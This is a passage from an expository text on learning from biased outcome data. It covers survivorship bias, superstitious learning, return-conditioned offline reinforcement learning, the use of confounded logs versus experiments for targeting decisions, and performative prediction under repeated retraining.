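Comparing averages also fails if the bad outcomes are missing. Suppose 100 firms adopt a cautious practice and each earns 5. Another 100 adopt a risky practice, and half of them earn 20 while the other half lose 10. Both practices average 5. If the 50 firms that lost money then close, a later observer will find 100 cautious firms earning 5 and 50 risky firms earning 20. The risky practice will look four times as profitable as the cautious one. The observer can't correct this without finding out how many firms tried the risky practice and what happened to the ones that closed.

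Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) points out that managers learn from other organizations but can observe only those that have survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful. A risky practice that is unrelated to performance among all firms can therefore appear beneficial among the survivors. Denrell argued that this makes concentrating resources look better than diversifying, and unreliable practices better than reliable ones. The argument shows how false beliefs about management can arise, but not how much of the usual advice is false.

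Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win over sceptics. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad idea loses the most money when its founder won't give up and persuades others to fund it. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they said they hadn't because they were interested in success.

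Firms promote managers whose risky decisions succeeded and remove many whose risky decisions failed, so ambitious juniors see mostly the first group. A sales log has a similar gap if sellers never enter the deals that collapse early. Studying only the deals that reached the proposal stage causes the same kind of selection error.

Denrell considers missing data only part of the problem, because people also describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. If a system stores managers' reasons and the managers write them down after the deal closes, the log may show a difference between winning and losing decisions that didn't exist when the managers made those decisions.

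### Superstitious learning and competency traps

Levitt and March described how organizations repeat routines that accompany success and drop those that accompany failure. They called it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how actions and outcomes are connected. This often happens when the outcome hardly depends on the action. Suppose 95% of deals close during a boom, whatever the seller does. A company that happens to start with routine B will see it succeed almost every time and keep using it, although routine C would have done just as well. In a slump, when nothing works, the company may keep switching routines in search of one that does.

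Targets can have the same effect. Every routine looks successful against a very low target and unsuccessful against a very high one. If each firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some firms may stay above it for years and credit whatever routine they happen to use. A company could discover the mistake by comparing B and C during the boom, but a company that always succeeds with one routine has little reason to try the other.

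*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* tested the idea on mergers between American banks. Mergers performed worse when managers thought their earlier acquisitions had been more successful. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and confident managers may have attempted harder mergers.

Even a company that runs a fair comparison can fall into a competency trap. People get better at what they practise, so a routine's success rate reflects their experience with it as well as its potential. Suppose B wins 30% of deals after years of use, while a new action wins 25% in its first trial but would win 40% once sellers had learned to do it well. The trial correctly shows that B works better with today's sellers, so the company abandons the action that would eventually have won more deals. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example of a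 technology that may have lasted because of this trap. They thought the trap less likely when the new routine is much better than the old one or when people learn it quickly.

### Why the top performer may be a poor model

Companies often copy their most successful competitors or sellers because they assume that the most skilful people get the best results. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which this is false. Early success often brings customers, money or attention, which lead to further success. This effect is stronger in some markets than in others, and an observer may not know how strong it is in a particular market. An extreme result then suggests that the firm is in a market where a lucky start can grow into a huge lead. Warwick Business School's *why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives the example of Microsoft, whose early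 lucky break was an introduction to IBM's chairman.

A simple example has 400 firms, half of them skilled. Half of the firms are in steady markets, where 60 of the 100 skilled firms and 20 of the 100 unskilled ones get good results, and none does better than that. The other half are in markets where early luck compounds. There, 22 of the 100 skilled firms and 18 of the 100 unskilled ones get spectacular results, and the rest do badly. So 75% of the firms with good results are skilled, but only 55% of those with spectacular results are. A manager looking for a firm to copy should therefore choose one with good results over one with spectacular results.

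This conclusion depends on the observer not knowing which kind of market each firm is in. Denrell and Liu acknowledge this limit in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. They describe a different pattern that can arise even when everyone knows that early success makes later success more likely. In this later model, expected quality rises with market share, falls over a middle range and then rises again. A product with a middling share probably had a lucky start, and a good product with the same start would have gained a larger share. They found this pattern between ticket sales and audience ratings for action and adventure films, but not for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas. The most popular products in this model are still the best on average, so the 2012 result is not a general rule against copying the leader.

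Someone who fails and then succeeds can also be more likely to be skilled than someone who succeeds twice. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, consider skilled people who succeed 60% of the time at first and unskilled people who succeed 40% of the time. A first success raises these chances to 70% and 59.5%. In one version, a first failure lowers them to 50% and about 5%. If the two groups are equally common, a person who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being skilled, while a person who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance. After a first success the two groups' chances are fairly close, so a second success is weak evidence of skill. The result holds only if early failure lowers unskilled people's chances much more than skilled people's.

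### Machine learning systems that imitate successful cases

Some machine learning methods use P(A | success) directly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to a high return, the total reward over a whole case. In the offline version, it learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything new. One approach, made popular in 2021 by Decision Transformer, trains a model to predict which action people took, given the situation and the return that followed. The user then sets a high target return, and the system takes the action the model predicts. *RvS* (2021) brings many such methods into a common framework.

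Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these models learn from unlimited data. In situation s, with target return g, the probability of choosing action a is:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This follows from Bayes' rule again, with P(a | s) describing current practice. In one of their examples, which uses simple numbers, people choose a good action in 10% of cases and it wins 90% of the time. They choose a bad action in the other 90% of cases and it wins 10% of the time. Both actions produce the same number of wins, so a system that targets a win chooses each half the time. It wins 50% of cases, when always choosing the good action would win 90%. Changing the target doesn't help, because the only other outcome is a loss.

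In another of their examples, similar to the safe project and the gamble, a safe action always yields a reward of 0.9, while a gamble has a 10% chance of yielding 1 and otherwise yields nothing. With a target of 1, the system always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. A target of 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know to set it.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested a system that copies actions from cases with good outcomes. They used a log of random actions, which rules out confounding. One of three actions always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. Among cases that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A system that copies those cases averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although the safe action always earns 1. More data doesn't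 help. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the system did no better when the researchers increased the data from 5% of the log to all five million steps.

The method works when luck plays no part in reaching the target. More precisely, Paster and colleagues proved that a system trained this way reliably reaches a target only if, given the situation and earlier actions, knowing that a case reached the target reveals nothing more about how chance events turned out. Replaying a successful sequence of moves works in a predictable game but may not in a conversation, which they list among the many real tasks that involve chance.

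Brandfonbrener and colleagues also calculated how far the average result can fall below the target. The shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the smallest share of logged cases that reached the target from any given starting situation, and H is the number of steps. This limit holds only if the target is reduced by each reward as it comes in. If ε is zero, there is no shortfall. But for a single step with 1% randomness and a target that 1% of cases reached, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the reward for one step lies between 0 and 1. When successes are that rare, 1% randomness could account for all of them.

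Even in predictable settings, the method needs a log that contains complete cases that went well, because it generally can't combine a good start from one case with a good finish from another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it on standard robot-control tasks, and on most of them it did worse than methods that estimate the value of each step. It did well on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect. They also analysed the simpler method of copying only the cases with the highest returns, which is close to what a company does when it studies its top sellers. This simpler method has similar weaknesses and discards any useful information in the other cases.

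Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which trains the system on average returns instead of each case's actual return. It groups cases with similar behaviour so that a case's group doesn't depend on how chance events turned out, and uses the group's average return as the target for every case in it. In the example of the safe project and the gamble, every gamble would get a target of 3, including the ones that paid 10, and every safe project would get 5. A system aiming for the highest target would then choose the safe project.

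ESPER earned the full reward of 1 in the gambling test and won 81% of its games of 2048, compared with 57% for the system that used actual returns. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action directly, also earned 1 in the gambling test and won 70% of its games of 2048. ESPER needs a fairly good model of how situations develop, and its results can vary with how the training happens to group the cases.

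## When a biased estimate still leads to the right decision

A badly wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a phone call raises a customer's chance of buying by 10 points, but a confounded log makes the gain look like 30. A company that phones whenever the gain exceeds 2 points will phone this customer either way.

Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost, who study machine learning in business, have built the strongest case for using confounded data on this observation. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, set out the argument. Proofs and tests followed in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (2025). The argument has four premises:

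1. To decide well, an organization needs to know only whether an effect exceeds some threshold, or which cases have the larger effects.
2. Confounding can distort the size of an estimate without changing either answer.
3. Logs are large and cheap, so estimates from them vary less by chance than estimates from a small experiment.
4. Experiments cost money, and they also cost results, because chance decides who gets the action.

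If all four conditions hold, a model trained on a confounded log can make decisions as good as, or better than, those of a model trained on an experiment. This applies directly to an outcome-correlated recommender that chooses between two actions. A system that scores "call" and "don't call" and picks the higher score is estimating the effect of calling from the log and choosing "call" if the estimate is above zero.

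### Judging a model by its decisions

An effect model estimates how much an action changes the outcome for a given kind of case. Researchers usually judge such a model by how far its estimates fall from the true effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost would judge it by its regret, which is the average outcome an organization loses by following the model instead of always making the best decision:

Regret = E[Y(a\*(X)) − Y(â(X))]

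Here a\*(x) is the best action for cases in situation x, and â(x) is the action the model chooses.

In the example of the executive and the committed buyer, the recommender estimates the executive's effect at 19 points when the true effect is −5, so its estimate is 24 points too high. It sends the executive to every deal, and its regret is 5 points, or 50 wins in 1,000 deals. An estimate of −29 would be 24 points too low, but its regret would be zero because the company would correctly decide not to send the executive.

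A model trained to make good choices can therefore beat one trained to estimate effects accurately. In theory, enough data should close the gap, but Fernández-Loría and Provost cite work on building Spotify playlists in which a gap remained with more than half a billion observations.

### How bias and chance combine

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another. (Individual differences that the recorded features can't explain add further error that no model can remove.) Estimates from logs usually have more bias but less variance than estimates from small experiments, so choosing between them involves a bias–variance trade-off.

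In a decision, the direction of the bias matters as well as its size. Fernández-Loría and Provost measure this with what they call boundary bias, b/m. The numerator b is the true effect minus the average estimate, and the denominator m is the true effect minus the threshold for acting. If b/m is 0.6, the bias has carried the estimate 60% of the way from the truth to the threshold. They prove that the log gives fewer wrong decisions than an unbiased experiment when

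b/m < 1 − √γ

where γ is the variance of the log's estimate divided by the variance of the experiment's. The proof assumes that both estimates follow a normal distribution.

If the boundary bias is above 1, the log's average estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, and the experiment always does better. If it is between 0 and 1, a large enough log can make up for its bias. If it is negative, the bias pushes the estimate further in the right direction, and the log does better whenever its variance is no larger than the experiment's.

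The executive's 400 committed buyers give a boundary bias of −24/−5 = 4.8, so more data of the same kind won't help. But suppose the managers are poor judges of commitment and only 54% of the executive's deals have committed buyers. The effect estimated from the log is then −1.8 points, and the boundary bias is 0.64. With 10,000 such deals, the log would lead to the wrong decision only about 3% of the time. A randomized experiment with 200 deals would lead to the wrong decision about 23% of the time, and it would need about 1,300 deals to be as reliable as the log.

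Boundary bias depends on the true effect, which the company is trying to find out. Suppose the managers are good judges again, but the executive does raise the chance of winning each deal by 5 points. The log would show a gain of 29 points, the boundary bias would be −4.8, and following the log would lead to the right decision. The company can't tell from the log alone which of these two situations it is in.

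### When an experiment pays for itself

An experiment has a cost even if it is free to run, because the company gives up the results it would have had by following its existing model. Fernández-Loría and Provost compare this cost with the benefit of better decisions afterwards. Their break-even ratio is

(G_log − G_random) / (G_exp − G_log)

where each G is the average gain per case from one way of deciding: following the log-trained model, treating people at random as the experiment does, or following the experiment-trained model. The experiment pays if the number of cases still to decide, divided by the number in the experiment, exceeds this ratio.

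For example, suppose a company can make an offer to customers who might leave. The log-trained model's choices retain 4 extra customers per 100, random offers retain 2, and the experiment-trained model's choices retain 5. An experiment that assigns offers at random among 4,000 customers therefore retains 80 fewer of them than the log-trained model would. The ratio is (4 − 2)/(5 − 4) = 2, so the experiment increases the total number retained only if the company has more than 8,000 other customers to decide about.

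The calculation gives a different answer when following the recommendation drawn from the log is worse than choosing at random. Sending the executive to every deal lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points, while sending the executive to a random half lowers it by 2.5. The company would therefore win 25 more of 1,000 deals by running an experiment than by following the recommender, even before it used the results.

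### A test on 7,700 simulated data sets

Fernández-Loría and Provost studied how often confounded data are good enough, using data sets from a 2016 competition for causal methods. These combine 58 real features of 4,802 people with simulated treatments and outcomes. There are 100 data sets for each of 77 scenarios, which differ, for example, in how much the treatment's effect varies between people. Because the outcomes are simulated, the researchers knew each person's outcome with and without treatment and could calculate what any set of decisions would achieve.

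The researchers added hidden confounding by shifting the outcomes of all treated people by the same amount, from −100% to +100% of the average effect. At +100%, the average effect in the data is twice the true one, and at −100% it is zero. They trained one model on 4,000 confounded cases and others on experiments with 250 to 4,000 cases. They then used each model to select whom to treat among the remaining 802 people, choosing everyone with a positive estimated effect.

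When the bias was moderate and the experiment was small, the log-trained model often did at least as well. When both models had 4,000 cases, the experiment usually won:

| Hidden confounding | Data sets in which the log-trained model did at least as well |
|---|---|
| −100% | 1.2% |
| −50% | 11% |
| None | 47% |
| +50% | 22% |
| +100% | 20% |

Overestimating the treatment's effect did less damage than underestimating it because the bias favored the decision that was right for the average person. Overestimates could still lead the model to treat people whom the treatment harmed.

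Better decisions did not always justify the experiment. For the data sets in which the experiment led to better decisions than the log, and the log to better decisions than chance, the researchers calculated a break-even ratio: the number of further decisions needed per person in the experiment to make it worthwhile. With confounding of 50% in either direction, the median ratio was around 30, so an experiment on 4,000 people would be worthwhile only if the organization had about 120,000 further decisions to make. At +100%, the median was above 10. Even at −100%, more than a quarter of these data sets had a ratio above 4, so an experiment of the same size would require more than 16,000 further decisions.

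The test favored the log because it applied the same shift to every treated person, which leaves the order of the estimated effects unchanged. Real confounding may be much stronger for some people than for others. The range tested was also fairly narrow. An error of 24 points on an effect of −5 is 480% of the effect, and many errors in the Facebook comparisons also exceeded 100%.

### When confounding preserves the ranking

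An organization that can afford to treat only a tenth of its customers needs to know which tenth would benefit most, but it may not need to compare any effect with a threshold. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, separate three things a score can do: equal the effect, put people in the right order, or sort them correctly into those above and below a threshold. A score can order people correctly without equaling anybody's effect.

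Fernández-Loría and Provost worked out conditions under which a confounded estimate still gives the right order. They use U to stand for everything that makes a person likely to get the treatment, including things the log doesn't record. A person gets the treatment when U is above zero. They make three assumptions:

- **The shape of U.** The recorded features shift the average of U but not the spread around it, which follows a symmetric, single-peaked curve such as the normal distribution.
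- **Straight lines.** Both the outcome without treatment and the effect of treatment rise or fall in a straight line with U, and the slopes are the same whatever the recorded features.
- **Consistent moderation.** If people with higher U tend to have larger effects, then recorded features that go with higher U must not go with smaller effects for some other reason. The same holds in reverse.

Under these assumptions, the confounded estimates rank people correctly if, for everyone,

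s × r × (P(A = 1 | X) − 0.5) > 0

where s is how steeply the effect rises with U, and r is how steeply the outcome without treatment rises with U.

The probability of treatment affects the bias because the bias equals r times the average difference in U between treated and untreated people, plus a term for the difference in their treatment effects. The difference in U is smallest when half the people get the treatment. When nearly everyone gets it, the few who don't are unusual, and the difference is large. So if treatment is common and both slopes are positive, the people with the largest effects also have the most exaggerated estimates, and the estimates still rank people in the right order.

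The executive's deals don't meet this condition. Commitment makes buyers more likely to sign without the executive, so r is positive. But the executive lowers the chance of winning by the same 5 percentage points for both kinds of buyer, so s is zero. The last term is also zero because the executive joined exactly half the deals. Failing the condition doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, but a ranking wouldn't help here, because the customers all look alike in the log and the company needs to know whether the executive helps at all.

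A ranking can also be wrong when the log separates small customers from large ones. Suppose a visit from the executive raises the chance of winning a small customer by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of winning a large one by 5. Managers can't tell which small customers are committed, so the log correctly shows a gain of 5 points for small customers. They know the large customers well and send the executive mostly to the committed ones, so the log shows a gain of 19 points for large customers. A company that ranked customers by these estimates would send the executive to the large customers first, where the visits do harm.

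Fernández-Loría and Provost don't expect the first two assumptions to hold exactly, and they propose rough checks for the rest. An analyst would first see whether the probability of treatment is consistently above or consistently below 50%, a check that the company with the executive would fail. The analyst would then use the recorded features to guess the signs of s and r, see whether the sign condition holds, and look for features that break the third assumption. These guesses assume that unrecorded confounding runs in the same direction as recorded confounding, so passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable, though failing them is a good reason to distrust it.

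Fernández-Loría and Loría acknowledge that even a correct ranking doesn't show where to stop if an organization should act only when the effect exceeds a fixed amount.

### A favourable case in advertising

Fernández-Loría and Provost also tried their method on a randomized trial that the advertising company Criteo published. The trial covers nearly 14 million users, about 85% of whom Criteo targeted with ads. The ads raised the share of users who visited the advertiser's website by 1.03 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.70%.

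The researchers then deliberately confounded half of the data. They removed the 10% of targeted users who scored lowest on the feature that best predicts visits and the 10% of untargeted users who scored highest on it, then deleted the feature. Among the remaining 6.3 million or so users, the ads appeared to raise visits by 4.08 points, nearly four times the true effect. An effect model trained on these users corrected part of the error, but bias still made up 65% of its estimated effect.

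The confounded data passed all the checks with one minor exception. The estimated probability of treatment ranged from 82% to 100%, and users who were more likely to be targeted had higher predicted visits and larger estimated effects. The researchers compared the model trained on these data with one trained on 50,000 users from the original trial. The model trained on the smaller, unbiased data set estimated the average effect better. But the confounded model was generally better at choosing whom to target, except when the advertiser targeted only a small share of users.

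The researchers considered an advertiser who wanted to show ads to 30% of about 7 million users, and found that no experiment of any size would have improved the advertiser's choices enough to recover its cost.

They also calculated how much bias such an advertiser could tolerate, assuming that the bias is proportional to the effect. If an ad costs one cent and a visit is worth 50 cents, using the confounded model is profitable unless bias accounts for more than 86% of the estimated effect. An organization may therefore be able to act without knowing the exact bias if it has good reason to believe that the bias is below some limit.

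The case shows that severe bias can coexist with good targeting, though the conditions were favorable. Ads helped on average, nearly everyone was a target, and the advertiser was deciding how to distribute ads it already knew worked. The researchers could confirm the result only because they had randomized data. But the 2021 paper points out that judging a model's decisions usually takes far less experimental data than training a model. A company could therefore use confounded logs to choose whom to treat, then run a modest trial to test whether those choices are good.

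### Targeting people by their predicted outcome

Many companies use an outcome model to predict how each case will turn out, rather than estimating the effect of acting on it. They then act on the cases with the highest or lowest predictions. Advertisers show ads to likely buyers, and phone companies make offers to customers who seem likely to leave. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that this can work even though a likely buyer may buy without the ad, because a predicted outcome may be a good stand-in for the effect.

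They also tested this on Criteo's trial, using conversions (purchases and similar responses) as the outcome. An effect model estimated the ad's effect on each user. An outcome model, trained only on users in the untargeted group, predicted how likely each user was to convert without an ad. Although the effect model had more than six times as much training data, the outcome model was better at finding the users whom the ad would influence. The same features predicted both conversions and effects, but conversions were much easier to predict.

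Fernández-Loría and Provost expect outcome models to do well when outcomes and effects rise together, when outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and when the organization only needs a ranking. They also cite an advertising campaign for a food chain in which targeting likely buyers brought in 40% more prospective new customers than showing ads to the general population. Because the campaign was compared with untargeted ads, the result doesn't show that an effect model would have done worse.

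An outcome model doesn't reveal whether people with high or low predictions will respond best. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) shows how much this matters, using two randomized trials with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university and ideas42, a non-profit, sent some students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

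Suppose the university could remind only half its students. It might well choose those least likely to apply, since they seem to need the most help. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 trial to estimate how much of the benefit of reminding everyone each choice would have achieved:

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
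| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to an effect model | About 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simple model built on predicted outcomes | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students most at risk of not applying was much worse than choosing students at random. Targeting those most likely to apply would have worked well, but the outcome model alone could not have shown this. Jann Spiess, one of the researchers, had hoped that reminders would work best for unlikely applicants, but he said that prioritizing them would have meant "pursuing exactly the wrong people" (Walsh, 2024, *A.I. Can Help "Personalize" Policies to Reach the Right People*).

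The best method in the table combines the two kinds of model. It predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone. A reminder that raised a 50% chance to 56% would raise a 5% chance only to about 6%, and a 90% chance to 92%. The method therefore favours students whose chance of applying is near 50%. Its lead over the effect model is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. In simulations, the effect model did better than the simple model when effects varied a lot between students, and worse when they varied little.

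Customer retention is another case in which targeting by risk can fail. According to Athey and colleagues, Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) showed that a retention programme did considerably worse when aimed at the customers most likely to leave than when aimed at those on whom it had the largest estimated effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost also cite this work as a warning, and note that outcome models do poorly in retention because some offers have negative effects. A prediction that a customer will leave doesn't show whether an offer would keep them or drive them away.

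### The objection to predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole practice of "predictive optimization", their term for automated decisions that rely on machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents to test their thesis that the practice fails "on its own terms" (2024 version). They identify recurring flaws that technology can't easily fix, and conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer justifies how it avoids them.

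The work on confounded data suggests that a developer can sometimes meet this demand by running a randomized trial of the decisions and showing that people do better under them, even if the underlying predictions aren't causal. This reply seems strong for advertising and reminders, where the main question is how many people respond. It is weaker for pretrial detention, because a defendant can object to losing liberty over a prediction even if the policy works well on average. Fernández-Loría and Provost also acknowledge that a policy that is best on average can be worse for particular groups.

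The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The critique's four authors are all on the provisional author list of a later paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). That paper recommends treating the introduction of a predictive system as an intervention and measuring its effect on decisions and outcomes. Fernández-Loría and Provost also encourage organizations to run experiments on their targeting policies, including policies that use outcome models.

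Liu and colleagues collect mixed field results. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, data-assisted advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout prediction system suggested that it had little or no effect. Using an effect model doesn't guarantee success either. In a large trial, caseworkers given a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker largely ignored it.

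### Choosing among many actions

Most of this evidence is about deciding which cases should receive a single action. Managers often have to choose between several actions for the same case, and a prediction of the outcome may be little help in making that choice.

UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, had several possible remedies for overpayments but the resources to test only one. The risk model that Dees and colleagues built could not help the agency choose among them. Its email to high-risk customers did not significantly reduce overpayments.

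Liu, Barocas and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024). In one example, a college wants to keep students from dropping out. Some students need tutoring because they lack the necessary mathematics, while others need financial aid because they work too many hours. Midterm grades may predict who will drop out but don't show which kind of help a student needs.

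To illustrate their simplest model, suppose 75% of students have enough time, 75% know enough mathematics, the two are unrelated, and a student stays only if both are true. Aid always fixes a lack of time, and tutoring always fixes a lack of mathematics. Aid and tutoring each cost 30% of what the college gains by keeping a student.

A perfect prediction would identify the roughly 44 students in every 100 who will drop out, but not why. If the college gave them all financial aid, it would keep about 19 at a cost equivalent to 13 students, for a net gain of about 6. If it asked every student about working hours and gave aid to the 25 who lacked time, it would keep the same 19 at a cost equivalent to 7.5 students, for a net gain of about 11. The survey predicts dropping out less accurately but produces about twice the net gain. Liu and colleagues prove that, in yes-or-no models like this one,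 predicting the outcome is never the most valuable measurement for choosing an action, unless a single action is decisive. Their proof assumes that the college already knows how each action works.

An outcome-correlated recommender that scores every action avoids part of this problem, because it makes a separate prediction for each one. But the theorem about boundary bias covers only the choice between acting and not acting. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect the general idea to carry over to several actions, because errors do no harm if the best action still scores highest. That condition seems harder to meet with several actions, though, because staff use different actions for different kinds of customer, so each action's record has its own bias.

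For the customer who had stopped responding, the model estimated a 24% chance of a sale after another email, 27% after a week's wait and 31% after a phone call. If all three estimates were 6 points too high, the phone call would still be the best choice. But suppose sellers mostly phone customers who have shown some interest and email those who haven't. The true chances for this customer might then be 28% after an email, 27% after a wait and 25% after a call, in which case the system would recommend the worst option.

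Adding more actions can make this worse. The system recommends the action with the highest score, so it tends to favour actions whose records exaggerate their benefits. Each new action adds another chance that one of these will rank first.

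## Performative prediction: forecasts that change what they forecast

A model that predicts past cases well can become inaccurate because people act on its predictions. Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant becomes more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce the idea in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict.

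The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. People questioned whether accurate forecasts are possible under these conditions long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still turn out right, but they did not show how to find such a forecast.

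### Judging a model on the data it produces

Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of situations and outcomes that appears when an organization uses a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts). In Pearl's notation, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ). Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever the organization uses it.

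The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z, for example as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the cases. This gives two different meanings to "the best model":

- A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest average loss on D(θ_PS), the data it produces. If the organization retrains on those data, it gets the same model back.
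- A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk, with every candidate judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to sales. Suppose half of a company's customers are returning and half are new. If the model forecasts a 50% chance of a purchase for everyone, 60% of returning customers and 40% of new ones buy. But sellers work harder on customers with higher forecasts, so each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises the chance of a purchase by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by a quarter. The model forecasts 50% plus θ for returning customers and 50% minus θ for new ones.

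| Model | Forecast for returning customers | Share of them who buy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used forecasts | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

In general, θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the original gap from 50% (here 0.1) and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence (here 0.25).

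The optimal model's forecasts are 5 points too high for returning customers and 5 points too low for new ones. It still has the lowest error because its forecasts push the two groups' purchase rates further apart, which makes individual purchases easier to predict. The company gains nothing from this, since half of its customers buy under each of the three models.

A stable model is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. An organization can check stability with data from the model it is using, but to check optimality it must know how every other model would have changed the data (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). When forecasts have only a weak influence and the loss is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together. Otherwise, a stable model can be far from optimal (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021, *Outside the Echo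 Chamber*).

### When repeated retraining settles down

Most organizations retrain a model on recent data when its predictions become less accurate. Suppose a product sold an average of 20 units a month before the company had a forecasting model. Managers now assign stock and staff according to the forecast θ, and each unit of forecast adds half a unit to sales, so sales average 20 + 0.5θ.

The first model, trained on the old data, forecasts 20. Managers act on it and sales rise to 30. The retrained model forecasts 30, and sales rise to 35. The next two forecasts are 35 and 37.5, and later ones approach 40. A forecast of 40 produces average sales of 40, so retraining no longer changes it.

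Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, given enough data in each round, whenever

ε < γ/β

The three symbols describe how strongly the data react to the model and how the loss behaves:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
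- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss, which tells training which way to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β when an outcome or a parameter changes by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ holds the retrained model more firmly in place when the data shift.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error and a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the sales example, ε is 0.5 and the distance to 40 halves each time. If each unit of forecast added 1.5 units to sales, the forecasts would run 20, 50, 95 and keep growing. A self-defeating forecast can also converge. If each unit of forecast removed half a unit of sales, the forecasts would run 20, 10, 15, 12.5 and approach 13.3.

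The company may not need to wait for convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that combine a part unaffected by the model with a part proportional to its forecast, as in the sales example. Two rounds of retraining are enough to separate them. The forecast rose by 10 and then by 5, so the forecast's influence is 5/10 = 0.5, the unaffected part is 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, and the stable forecast is 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds, which is unlikely for monthly sales.

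Hardt also shows that adding a penalty for large forecasts can make retraining converge when the influence is strong. With an influence of 1.5 and a penalty that halves every retrained forecast, the forecasts settle at 40 while actual sales average 80. These forecasts are far too low, but they still rank the products correctly if forecasts influence all products equally. Hardt expects a click-prediction system to settle on the quality of items, even if the system's own ranking accounts for 90% of each click.

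Forecasts can rank products in the wrong order when they influence some products' sales more than others'. Suppose one product would sell 20 units without a forecast and has an influence of 0.5, while another would sell 24 and has an influence of 0.25. Ordinary retraining settles on forecasts of 40 and 32. Both are accurate, but the product that would sell less without a forecast has the higher one.

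### Accurate forecasts of bad results

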